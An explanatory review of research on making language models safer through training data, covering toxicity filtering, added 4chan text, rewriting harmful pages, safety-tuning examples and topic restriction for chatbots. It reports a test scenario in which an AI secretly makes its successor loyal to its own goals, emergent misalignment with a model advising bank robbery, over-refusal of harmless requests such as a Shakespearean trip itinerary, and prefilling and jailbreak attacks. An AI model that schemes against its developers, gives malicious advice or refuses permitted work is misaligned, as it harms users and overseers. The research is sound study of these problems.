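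GPT-2 had already been trained on plenty of abusive text before this extra training, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model is never trained on it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, filtered the text before pretraining instead. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4, without the old blocklist, and used Perspective to score the text the models generated. They also fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text and tested it on new examples, and they tested how well it answered questions on unrelated subjects, from biomedicine to common sense. The changes below are relative to a model trained on all of C4.

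| Text removed from C4 | Share of corpus removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 2% | No change | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 5% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 14% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 24% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 39% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a blocklisted word | 21% | −26% | −1.8% | Not given |
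| Scores below 0.06 (the least toxic text) | 8% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The developer had to remove 39% of the training text to halve the toxic output. The model's recognition of toxic text fell by 5.2% on average, and by much more on the hardest examples, which people had written to fool hate-speech classifiers. Its score on those fell from 84.2 to 75.6. A company that wanted one model both to chat and to moderate a forum would have reason to avoid this filter.

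Longpre and colleagues caution that the filtered models may have answered questions worse simply because they were trained on less text. The last row of the table suggests that this is not the full explanation, because the model trained without the *least* toxic text also had less training text but did better. Toxic text evidently comes mixed with useful text. In another corpus, the Pile, books scored high for quality but also had the most profanity and sexual content. Leaving them out reduced toxic output by 6% and question-answering performance by 2.7%.

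These figures come from one training run per filter, so the smallest differences could be chance. The study also used Perspective both to select the text to remove and to score the results. Any kind of abuse that Perspective misses would have stayed in the training data and gone uncounted in the output, so the real improvement may be smaller than the table suggests. Longpre and colleagues nevertheless concluded that during pretraining, developers should care more about a model's ability to recognise toxicity than about its tendency to produce it, because later training can curb that tendency.

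### Adding abuse on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard tested what happens when a developer adds toxic text to the training data and then corrects the model. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse, in steps of five percentage points from 0% to 25%. They kept the amount of C4 the same, so no model lost any clean text. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

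Before any correction, training on more 4chan text generally made the model's output more toxic. The researchers then tried several corrections, the simplest of which was an instruction to be respectful. Two others were kinds of fine-tuning, one on example conversations and one on pairs of answers, where the model learns to favour the better answer in each pair. The last method, steering, does not change the model's parameters. The researchers found the pattern of internal activity that goes with toxic text and pushed the activity away from it while the model was writing. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from Toxigen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups of people.

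| Correction | Model with no 4chan | Model with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

After every correction, the model whose training data included 4chan was less toxic than the clean model. The difference was small for fine-tuning on examples and very large for steering. However, strong steering did more damage to the 4chan model's ordinary writing. Its loss on normal web text, which was about 2.6 for both models before steering, rose to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. A fairer comparison is between the 4chan model under weak steering and the clean model under strong steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic, at 16.3 against 19.8, and its loss was only 2.65. The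 advantage was smaller on prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, where weak steering brought the 4chan model's toxicity to 20.1, about the same as the clean model's under medium steering, again with less damage.

Li and colleagues explain this with geometry. A model represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some of the directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept:

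E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all j ≠ i

Here v(i) is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. A value of 0 means that the concept has its own direction, and a value of 1 means that it shares its direction completely. If toxicity shared a direction with informal speech, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity would also make it more formal. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, but became less so as the researchers added examples of it.

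Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in Olmo-1B, which has 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between words. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's activity whether a text was toxic. When 4chan made up 25% of the training data, the classifiers were on average only about one percentage point more accurate than with none. But more of them were exceptionally accurate, which matters because steering acts only on the 30 heads with the most accurate classifiers. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they measured entanglement itself only in the toy model.

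Adding more 4chan data helped only up to a point. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose at higher shares, but stayed below the clean model's. For the two kinds of fine-tuning, the best share was between 10% and 15%. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated strings of text designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack worked on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the model with 10% 4chan data. That difference of 15 requests could be partly luck.

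The models were very small by current standards. They were pretrained on about one three-hundredth as much text as Olmo 3, and they scored between 31% and 33% on a general knowledge test where guessing scores 25%. Li and colleagues say that other developers would have to find their own best share by experiment. An ordinary web crawl already contains some abuse, so a developer might get much of the benefit by filtering less, without adding 4chan. The approach also has a weakness for open-weight models, because anyone who removes the correction gets a model that is more toxic than a filtered one would have been.

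Developers can also combine the two measures. Reflection filtered "not safe for work" content out of the pretraining text for its Beam model. It also trained a separate version of the model on safety principles and merged what that version had learned into the final model.

### Why facts are easier to leave out than rudeness

These results contrast with those of the biology experiments, in which removing documents left models ignorant of the subject and hard to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of what the developer is trying to remove. A scientific fact is precise, and only a few documents contain it. A model that was never trained on text stating which mutation helps a particular virus to spread is unlikely to infer it from recipes and football reports. Rudeness doesn't depend on such a fact, because a model that has learned ordinary words and how people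 quarrel can produce an insult that appears nowhere in its training data. Complying with a harmful request is similar, since a model can learn the habit of answering from harmless questions.

*Safety Pretraining* and a study by Li and colleagues both found that harmful training data sometimes led to safer models, and suggested that a model may need to understand bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues offer a narrower hypothesis, that this is true of behaviour but not of knowledge. They tested several models from *Safety Pretraining* and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. A few examples of bad behaviour in the prompt could also get past the filtered models' safeguards.

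Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment is a good test of the earlier hypothesis, which predicts that a model that never learned medicine would have trouble refusing medical questions. Instead, the model trained with medical words hidden refused these questions better than an unfiltered model, probably just by spotting unfamiliar words. That cue is missing for toxicity, because polite text still contains most of the words people use in insults. A model trained on polite text has to judge how those words are being used, and it needs examples to do that.

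The same experiment shows that a model can do little with unfamiliarity alone. Rathi and Radford trained classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that filtered models could separate medical words from other words almost as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about infections while still answering questions about headaches.

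Recent reviews mostly agree with O'Brien and colleagues, though partly because they draw on the same few experiments. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that filtering may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against offensive text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls filtering effective against "some undesired capabilities" and adds that whether a text is harmful depends on its context, which is a bigger problem for insults than for virology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also concludes that filtering out whole fields of science gives durable protection, while filtering for toxicity or niche scientific topics does not. Niche topics are still knowledge, so the distinction between knowledge and behaviour can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps protection depends on how much of the missing material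 a model can rebuild from what remains. Filtering out a narrow topic leaves more closely related material in place than filtering out a whole field does.

Another possible explanation is that toxicity filters miss some abusive text, and the "clean" models learned from it. Experiments with text have not distinguished between these two explanations, but a study of image models offers a hint. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts mostly written to provoke unsafe pictures. A model trained without any of the images that a classifier flagged still produced unsafe pictures for 16.6% of the prompts. Removing every image flagged by any of four classifiers lowered this only to 13.6%.

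### Behaviour that filtering did change

The strongest evidence that filtering can change behaviour comes from tests of models that were told they were AI assistants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about misbehaving AI. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and gave them thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The unfiltered model chose the bad action in 45% of the main scenarios. The researchers also used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, and the model trained on the remaining data chose the bad action in 31%.

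Filtering did change behaviour here, which doesn't fit a simple rule that it works only on knowledge. The result may fit the idea that a model uses the remaining text to rebuild what was filtered out, since a model that has read little about AI has less to go on when it guesses how an AI would act. But adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. When Tice and colleagues kept the original text and added invented documents about AIs behaving well, amounting to about 1% of the training data, the model chose the bad action only 9% of the time. Many of those documents described situations much like those in the test, which might have made it too easy. However, the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

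They then gave all the models the same fine-tuning, which included many safety examples. With a system prompt asking for good behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Their result for bad examples resembles that of Li and colleagues. A model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs was worse than the unfiltered model before fine-tuning and better afterwards. But other ways of adding bad examples made the model worse even after fine-tuning.

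Adding good examples lowered average scores on general tests by at most four percentage points. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added the examples only in midtraining, the last tenth of the base model's training, so a developer can try this on an existing model.

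## Which training examples teach a chatbot to respond well?

The best examples for teaching a chatbot to handle hostile or dangerous messages pair such a message with a good reply. In several experiments, adding good replies or examples produced safer models than only deleting bad text. But too many examples of refusals make a chatbot refuse harmless questions, and enough wrong answers on one subject can make it give malicious answers on others.

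### Deleting an exchange or changing the reply

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook compared deleting offensive exchanges with rewriting them. They worked on BlenderBot, a chatbot already trained on 1.5 billion examples of Reddit conversation.

In one exchange in Xu and colleagues' data, someone says they hate everyone and asks whether that is acceptable. The reply is "I accept that I hate you too." A developer who filters the data deletes the whole exchange once a classifier flags it. With the method the researchers call baked-in safety, the developer keeps the hostile message and replaces only the reply with an offer to talk about something else, in this case the shop chain Party City. Software picked the new subject at random from a list of 1,087 harmless ones.

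They kept the hostile messages because users do send them, and a model trained without them has no examples of how to respond. Their models also tended to copy phrases from the user, so a model without this training might repeat an insult.

They compared the treatments directly only in small models of 400 million parameters. One model trained without any flagged exchange, which left 70% of the data. Another trained without anything by authors who often wrote offensive posts, which left 30%. For the baked-in model, they replaced the reply in half of the flagged exchanges and deleted the other half. They then fine-tuned every model on friendly conversations written by paid workers. The table shows how often a classifier flagged the models' replies to Reddit conversations.

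| Treatment of the Reddit data | Flagged after pretraining | Flagged after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.9% | Not given |
| Delete everything by frequent offenders | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Delete flagged exchanges | 5.8% | 6.8% |
| Replace replies | 0.05% | 13.2% |
| Replace replies, and add many such examples to the fine-tuning | – | 0.2% |

After pretraining, the baked-in model looked almost perfect, but it changed the subject too often. Its replies shared only half as many words with real human replies as the other models' replies did. Fine-tuning on friendly conversation fixed this but also undid most of what it had learned, leaving it about twice as offensive as the models trained after data was deleted. It outperformed those models only when the fine-tuning also included plenty of the replacement replies. A developer who teaches good replies early therefore has to keep teaching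 them in the later stages.

Xu and colleagues then applied baked-in safety to the full 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot model. They did not train a version of this size with deletion, so they compared the results with the unmodified model. Raters judged replies to 180 conversations in which people had tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. They found 55% of the original model's replies acceptable, compared with 75.6% after fine-tuning with replaced replies and 68.3% when the replaced replies were also used in pretraining.

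The safer, baked-in model was about as pleasant to talk to as the original. When raters chose which of the two they would prefer for a long conversation, they picked the baked-in model 46% of the time, which is not a significant difference. A version that always gave the same apologetic reply did significantly worse, at 40%. The baked-in model changed the subject in about two-thirds of its replies to Reddit conversations, but almost never when people chatted with it normally.

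However, the same classifier helped more as a guardrail, checking messages and replies during the conversation instead of only preparing the training data. With the guardrail, raters found 87.2% of replies acceptable. Xu and colleagues still saw a use for training safety into the model itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the guardrail out.

A random change of subject is also a crude reply. Xu and colleagues did not study how a chatbot should answer someone who talks of self-harm, but a sudden question about paddleboarding would be a terrible response. Research they cite on abusive messages doesn't identify one best reply. Users enjoyed apologetic, sympathetic replies more than evasive ones in one set of studies, but in another, evasion did more than sympathy to stop users from offending again.

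### Rewriting harmful web pages

Most pretraining text is not conversation, so it has no reply to replace. *Safety Pretraining*, written mostly by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, rewrote whole web pages instead. It scored each page from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful) and used the score to decide how to treat it.

A language model rewrote pages that scored between 1 and 3, keeping the facts and explaining what was harmful. One page displayed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, in an image gallery with an invitation to post comments. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind the killings.

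The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant refuses. The assistant had to acknowledge the request without judging the person, say clearly that it could not help, explain why, and offer an alternative where there was one. The researchers also turned the conversations into articles about the ethics of the request, and called these articles "moral education".

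The researchers tested these additions one at a time in models with 1.7 billion parameters. After the same kind of safety fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Even harmless training can weaken refusals, so the researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
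|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education added | 20.0% |

Training only on harmless pages made the model slightly less safe than leaving the data alone, but adding each kind of rewritten text then made it safer. The researchers always added the material in the same order, so we can't tell from the table how much the moral education would achieve without the refusals. The average score on nine general tests barely changed, from 42.8% with ordinary text to 42.9% with all the additions.

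One further step reduced the rate to about 8%. The researchers scattered a warning marker through harmful text during pretraining, so the model learned to associate the marker with harm. As the finished model writes, software can estimate how likely the marker is to follow each possible continuation and discard the half it is most likely to follow.

### Refusals that make no sense

A model trained on many refusals might also refuse harmless requests. *Safety Pretraining* tests this with 300 that sound alarming or touch on controversial subjects, and reports no increase in refusals. However, its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal.

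In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a more serious problem, which is that the published model refused some everyday requests. When a user planning a trip to Japan asked for an itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, the model refused, partly because this was "not a culturally appropriate or historically accurate way to plan a trip". It also declined to write an advertisement for a comfortable nappy, on the grounds that it could not promote children's products.

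Both refusals follow the instructions closely, with a polite apology, a reason and an alternative, but the reasons make no sense. The model seems to have learned the format of a reasoned refusal without learning when to refuse.

A language model judged 88.7% of the answers that the model trained on rewritten web pages gave to 300 everyday requests helpful, compared with 93.7% for a model that Li, Tang and colleagues had trained on ordinary text. On a test of following precise instructions, such as avoiding commas, the model trained on rewritten pages scored 13% and theirs scored 27%. Li, Tang and colleagues blame over-refusal for both results, but the two models also had different fine-tuning, so the rewritten pages may not be the only cause. The two teams' results can both be right, since a model may handle questions that merely sound dangerous well and still handle requests involving Shakespeare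 badly.

### Harmful answers from harmless facts

Li, Tang and colleagues also doubt that any selection of safe text is enough, because a model can combine harmless facts into a harmful answer. They tested this in an invented medical world, where they could control every fact a small model learned.

In this world, compounds cause outcomes, some of which are dangerous. A patient may reasonably ask what a compound does, even if the answer is heart failure. The researchers counted a question as harmful only if it asked what would cause a dangerous outcome, such as heart failure. They removed every training text that led from a dangerous outcome to its cause, but kept the texts about side effects.

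The model could still work backwards. In a prefilling attack, where the attacker writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues it, the model gave the correct harmful answer 30.6% of the time. Fine-tuning it on harmless examples raised the figure to 43.2%. Rewriting the harmful texts as warnings was even less effective, with corresponding rates of 43.0% and 62.0%, presumably because a warning about what causes heart failure still names the cause. Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome stopped the attacks, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

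Their alternative, safety reflection, trains a model to check text as it writes. The researchers split each training document into passages of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier inserted a "safe" or "unsafe" label after each one. Unsafe labels also included the kind of harm, and the text ended there. The researchers did the same to the answers in the fine-tuning examples. The trained model adds these labels to its own writing and stops when it produces an unsafe one.

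In one test, an attacker asked how to break into a car and supplied the start of an answer. The model completed the first step, labelled it an illegal act and stopped. In the invented medical world, safety reflection cut the two attacks' success rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, while accuracy on legitimate questions was 75%.

Li, Tang and colleagues also tried it on models with 1.7 billion parameters and real web text. This table shows how often a prefilling attack led to a harmful answer:

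| Where the verdicts appeared | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

As with BlenderBot, safety training during pretraining did not help unless fine-tuning continued it. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which helps developers who can't afford to repeat pretraining. The model trained with verdicts at both stages also gave helpful answers to 96% of the everyday requests, so this kind of safety training did not make it refuse more.

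Safety reflection suits a paid service better than an open-weight model. The researchers assumed that when customers fine-tune a model through a service, the developer can mix in 30 of its own examples and make every answer start with a verdict. With those precautions, none of the model's answers were harmful after fine-tuning on mathematics, and 7% were harmful after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without them, the rates were 20.8% and 79.5%. The method also can't prevent the first part of a harmful answer, because the model has to write a passage before judging it.

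### Stories about well-behaved AI

Tice and colleagues found that adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data worked far better than deleting text about AI. Models made bad choices 9% of the time with the added documents and 31% of the time with the deletions. On scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 6% and 22%.

Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action, rejects it and explains why, an example that deleting data can't provide.

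The developer needs a lot of these documents, but language models can write them. Tice and colleagues had models generate about 2,800 for each of 2,671 test questions, in forms such as news reports, lectures and science fiction. A developer can add the documents even after midtraining. One model was trained on them only in an extra stage that made up about 1% of its training. After fine-tuning, it chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout.

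Most of the benefit survived fine-tuning, but the model trained on good examples became slightly worse during it. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch in subject matter. Their documents concerned deception and the pursuit of power, whereas the safety examples in fine-tuning mostly concerned users who ask for toxic or dangerous material. Developers probably can't rely on examples of refusing such requests to discourage deception.

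Adding the documents late also reduced general ability less. Average scores on seven tests fell by two percentage points, compared with four when the documents were included throughout. Some individual scores fell further. On easy science questions, the score dropped from 85% to 74% with documents throughout, but only to 83% with documents added late. The training was too expensive to repeat, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

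The 9% figure does not estimate how often a chatbot would misbehave in use. The test gives the model two ready-made options, but a real assistant would first have to notice that it faced a choice, perhaps halfway through a long task. The test also measures which action the model predicts an AI assistant would take, rather than what the model itself would do. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were too weak for more realistic tests. They also left out several kinds of training that leading developers now use after pretraining, any of which might strengthen or erase the effect.

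### How many safety examples are enough?

Even a small number of fine-tuning examples can change a model's behaviour. In 2021 Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison, then at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 hand-written examples of good answers to sensitive questions, and its output became less toxic.

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how the effect depends on the number of examples. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on 20,000 ordinary instructions with good answers. This made the model helpful to everyone, including people with bad intentions, and it gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked.

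They then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to the 20,000 ordinary ones. Each paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer, usually a refusal, written by another language model. Even 100 examples made the model's answers less harmful, and between 500 and 1,000 made them much less harmful. Scores on general tests stayed about the same. On one set of yes-or-no questions, for example, the model scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

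General tests did not reveal this drawback, because none of their questions sound dangerous. Bianchi and colleagues therefore used 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples wrongly refused or objected to more than half of these questions. The researchers suspect that it had learned to react to words like "kill" because its training data had few harmless questions containing them. If so, an owner who adds refusals to the training data should also add harmless questions of this kind with proper answers. Likewise, an owner who fine-tunes a chatbot to decline off-topic requests should include proper answers to allowed questions that resemble off-topic ones.

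The wording of the examples also mattered. Some models learned from questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and others from instructions such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions were more likely to obey harmful instructions, even though both sets of examples covered the same subjects. Even a model trained without safety examples would usually disagree when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it would still write an argument for the claim if told to.

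The exact numbers may not apply to today's models. Bianchi and colleagues tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and did not establish whether larger models need more examples or fewer. They also tested only direct requests, not the tricks that determined attackers use.

### When bad examples spread

Fine-tuning a chatbot on a few thousand bad examples can make it behave badly on subjects those examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

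*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and found that it also occurs in subjects other than code. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each question, it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers, then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions.

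Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model broadly malicious, while training on correct answers did not. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones, so someone skimming the data could miss the more harmful examples. Earlier safety training gave no meaningful protection, as copies of GPT-4o with and without it became about equally malicious.

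The effect also appears in open models. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, more than 40% of its answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended. The rate was highest for questions about safety and harm, but it was also high for everyday questions about relationships.

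Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Rathi and Radford used to label medical words. They compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned copy they examined. Strengthening this feature made the original model malicious, and weakening it made a misaligned copy behave better.

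This suggests why the effects of such narrow training spread. GPT-4o had presumably learned from its pretraining text how many kinds of characters talk, including ones who enjoy causing harm. Fine-tuning on bad car advice could teach the model thousands of separate falsehoods about cars, but bringing out a character who gives bad advice on everything can fit the same examples more simply. After similar training, OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, sometimes mentioned such a character, for instance a "bad boy persona".

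Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on stories about good AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, although if that explanation is right, it might be expected to help by making a better character easier to bring out. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied fine-tuning's learning schedule, which sets how strongly each step of training changes the model. In the one case they tried, they found no schedule that taught the narrow task equally well and left the model better behaved.

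### Fine-tuning on company data

An insurance company might fine-tune a chatbot on thousands of old customer conversations, some of which contain wrong advice. In these experiments, by contrast, a language model deliberately wrote nearly every answer to be wrong. Real records usually mix right and wrong answers, and the wrong ones err in different ways.

Wang and colleagues found that when training data mixed right and wrong answers, the damage depended on the share of wrong ones. When they fine-tuned on human-written text, the model became broadly malicious only if it was already slightly misaligned or if the fine-tuning also made it somewhat incoherent. Both findings are reassuring for a company with reasonably accurate records.

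Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tried to find how much of the training data can be wrong before a model becomes unsafe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in coding, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the examples correct. Their graphs show little malicious behaviour in finance, health or law until more than 75% of the examples were wrong, and none in coding from sets that mixed correct and wrong examples. Yet elsewhere they write that 10% wrong data is enough to make a model dramatically less safe. They contradict themselves on this several times, and two of the three work for a company that supplies training data, so the warning deserves some scepticism. They consistently advise that at least half of the examples should be correct.

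For most companies, then, carelessly chosen data is more likely to produce a chatbot that gives wrong answers about insurance than one that recommends robbing banks. The second outcome is probably more likely if the errors share a pattern. For example, if staff in the old conversations had routinely told customers that valid claims were not covered, their answers would be subtly wrong, consistent and harmful to the person asking, much like the ones Wang and colleagues used.

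Testing the finished chatbot only on insurance questions could miss emergent misalignment, which shows up in other subjects. The company should also ask it about money troubles, health and personal relationships, and compare its answers with the model's answers before fine-tuning. If the chatbot is misaligned, further fine-tuning on a small number of good examples may fix it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on good examples, and 200 of them removed the misalignment completely. Good examples worked even when they were unrelated to the original bad ones.

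Accurate data can cause a different problem, since fine-tuning even on school mathematics makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The company could mix safety examples into its own data, starting with a few hundred and checking that the chatbot doesn't start refusing harmless requests. If the chatbot only needs to know the company's policies, the company could avoid fine-tuning altogether and supply the relevant documents with each question.

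### Do good lessons spread too?

Developers can't write an example for every situation, so the most valuable examples improve behaviour in situations they don't describe. In *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some success with this in older Claude models. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test using fictional dilemmas, even though it had only played the adviser in training. Stories about AI behaving well also helped, as did documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

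Training on cases that closely resembled the test was less useful. It improved the test score but made no difference in separate audits of the model's behaviour. This is a reason to be cautious about any result where the training examples resemble the test questions, including part of what Tice and colleagues found.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some lessons can carry over, which is compatible with Lindsey's account of what often happens.

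Models seem to generalize more readily from bad examples than from good ones. Six thousand pieces of bad car advice were enough to make a model recommend bank robbery, whereas Bianchi and colleagues' refusals did not fully carry over from questions to instructions on the same subjects. The 200 good examples that repaired a misaligned model probably restored old behaviour rather than teaching anything new, because the model had behaved well before the bad fine-tuning.

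## How does an owner keep a chatbot to permitted topics?

An owner can block forbidden words, tell the model which subjects to discuss, have another model sort messages by subject, script the conversation, or train the model to decline off-topic requests. In published comparisons, instructions alone let many off-topic requests through. Training worked much better, but less well on kinds of requests missing from the training examples.

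Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot that should explain accounts, cards and payments, but should not recommend investments or discuss anything unrelated to the bank. The chatbot should answer a customer who asks how to replace a lost card, and decline a request for a poem about autumn. It is harder to handle a customer who asks whether their money would do better in the bank's savings account or its share fund, because the chatbot may describe both products but shouldn't say which one to choose.

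### Blocking words

A blocklist works with any chatbot, because it needs only the text of the messages. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, offers one in Bedrock, its service for companies that use AI models. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, an owner can enter up to 10,000 items of one to three words each, and the filter blocks exact matches.

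If the bank adds "poem" to its list of blocked words, it stops the request for a poem but not a request for a few rhyming lines about autumn. Adding "share fund" blocks the fund question, but also customers who only want to know their fund's balance. The question about the lost card gets through unless the customer swears and the bank has switched on the profanity filter.

An owner can also apply a blocklist to the chatbot's replies, but this helped only a little with BlenderBot, as with GPT-2. Xu and colleagues report that a classifier flagged 10.0% of BlenderBot's replies to Reddit conversations without a blocklist, and 9.1% and 7.9% with two different blocklists. A blocklist works better for fixed names, such as those of competitors' products, which AWS suggests blocking.

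### Instructing the model

The bank can use a system prompt to express a distinction that no list of words can, such as "describe our products but do not recommend one". The model can also recognise a request for rhyming lines as a request for a poem.

System prompts can be long. For *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) had a language model write system prompts for hundreds of customer-service situations, then sorted the instructions in a sample of them. On average, a prompt had five or six instructions about how the conversation should proceed, two or three each about tone and permitted subjects, and one about forbidden subjects.

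But a model may not follow its instructions. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) told a model to answer only requests about sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative, and to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." When they asked it for a letter to a younger self, it wrote one that began "Dear Younger Me".

Sreedhar and colleagues tested several models with off-topic messages that experts had written for banking conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo declined 52.5% of them, while the open-weight model Mixtral declined 5%.

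Models also answered more off-topic messages as conversations went on. In a separate test, Mixtral answered 26% of off-topic messages at the first turn of a conversation and 52% at the ninth. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 14% and 19%. A bank that tested its chatbot only with opening messages would miss this increase.

These models date from 2023. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tests newer ones, including with off-topic questions disguised as routine work in the chatbot's field.

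### Sorting messages by subject

An owner who doesn't rely on the model to recognize which topics are off-limits can use a separate classifier to detect them. Xu and colleagues built one for topics where a chatbot might upset people or give unsound advice: politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sexual content and relationships.

The researchers needed many labelled messages and took them from Reddit, where users have already sorted themselves into forums by subject. They collected lists of forums on each sensitive subject, treated all other forums as safe, and trained a classifier with 256 million parameters to tell which subject a discussion came from. These labels contain errors, since people in a religious forum also talk about football. To check the classifier, the researchers therefore paid pairs of people to discuss the sensitive subjects, which gave them 1,811 test examples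 from 131 conversations.

| Subject | Sensitive examples caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 88.5% | 87.6% |
| Religion | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| Drugs | 79.7% | 89.0% |
| Medical advice | 70.8% | 82.4% |
| Sexual content and relationships | 32.1% | 77.7% |

The result in the last row is poor, probably because the training forums were mostly about sex, while the test conversations were about relationships. A classifier for offensive language flagged only 9.6% of the same examples, so a moderation filter can't keep a chatbot to permitted topics.

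When the topic classifier flagged the user's message or the chatbot's reply, the chatbot changed the subject with the same canned reply that the baked-in model had learned. In the test with goading conversations, this raised the share of acceptable replies from 55% to 73.3%. Adding the topic classifier to the researchers' best offensive-language classifier raised the share from 94.4% to 96.6%.

However, in ordinary conversation it made the chatbot change the subject in 8% of replies, about three times as often as a basic classifier for offensive language did. Only 37% of raters preferred this version to the original. But raters liked a version with both classifiers as much as the original, and the researchers could not explain why. They recommended using the classifier for offensive language alone. A bank might reasonably decide otherwise, since few customers contact it to talk about religion.

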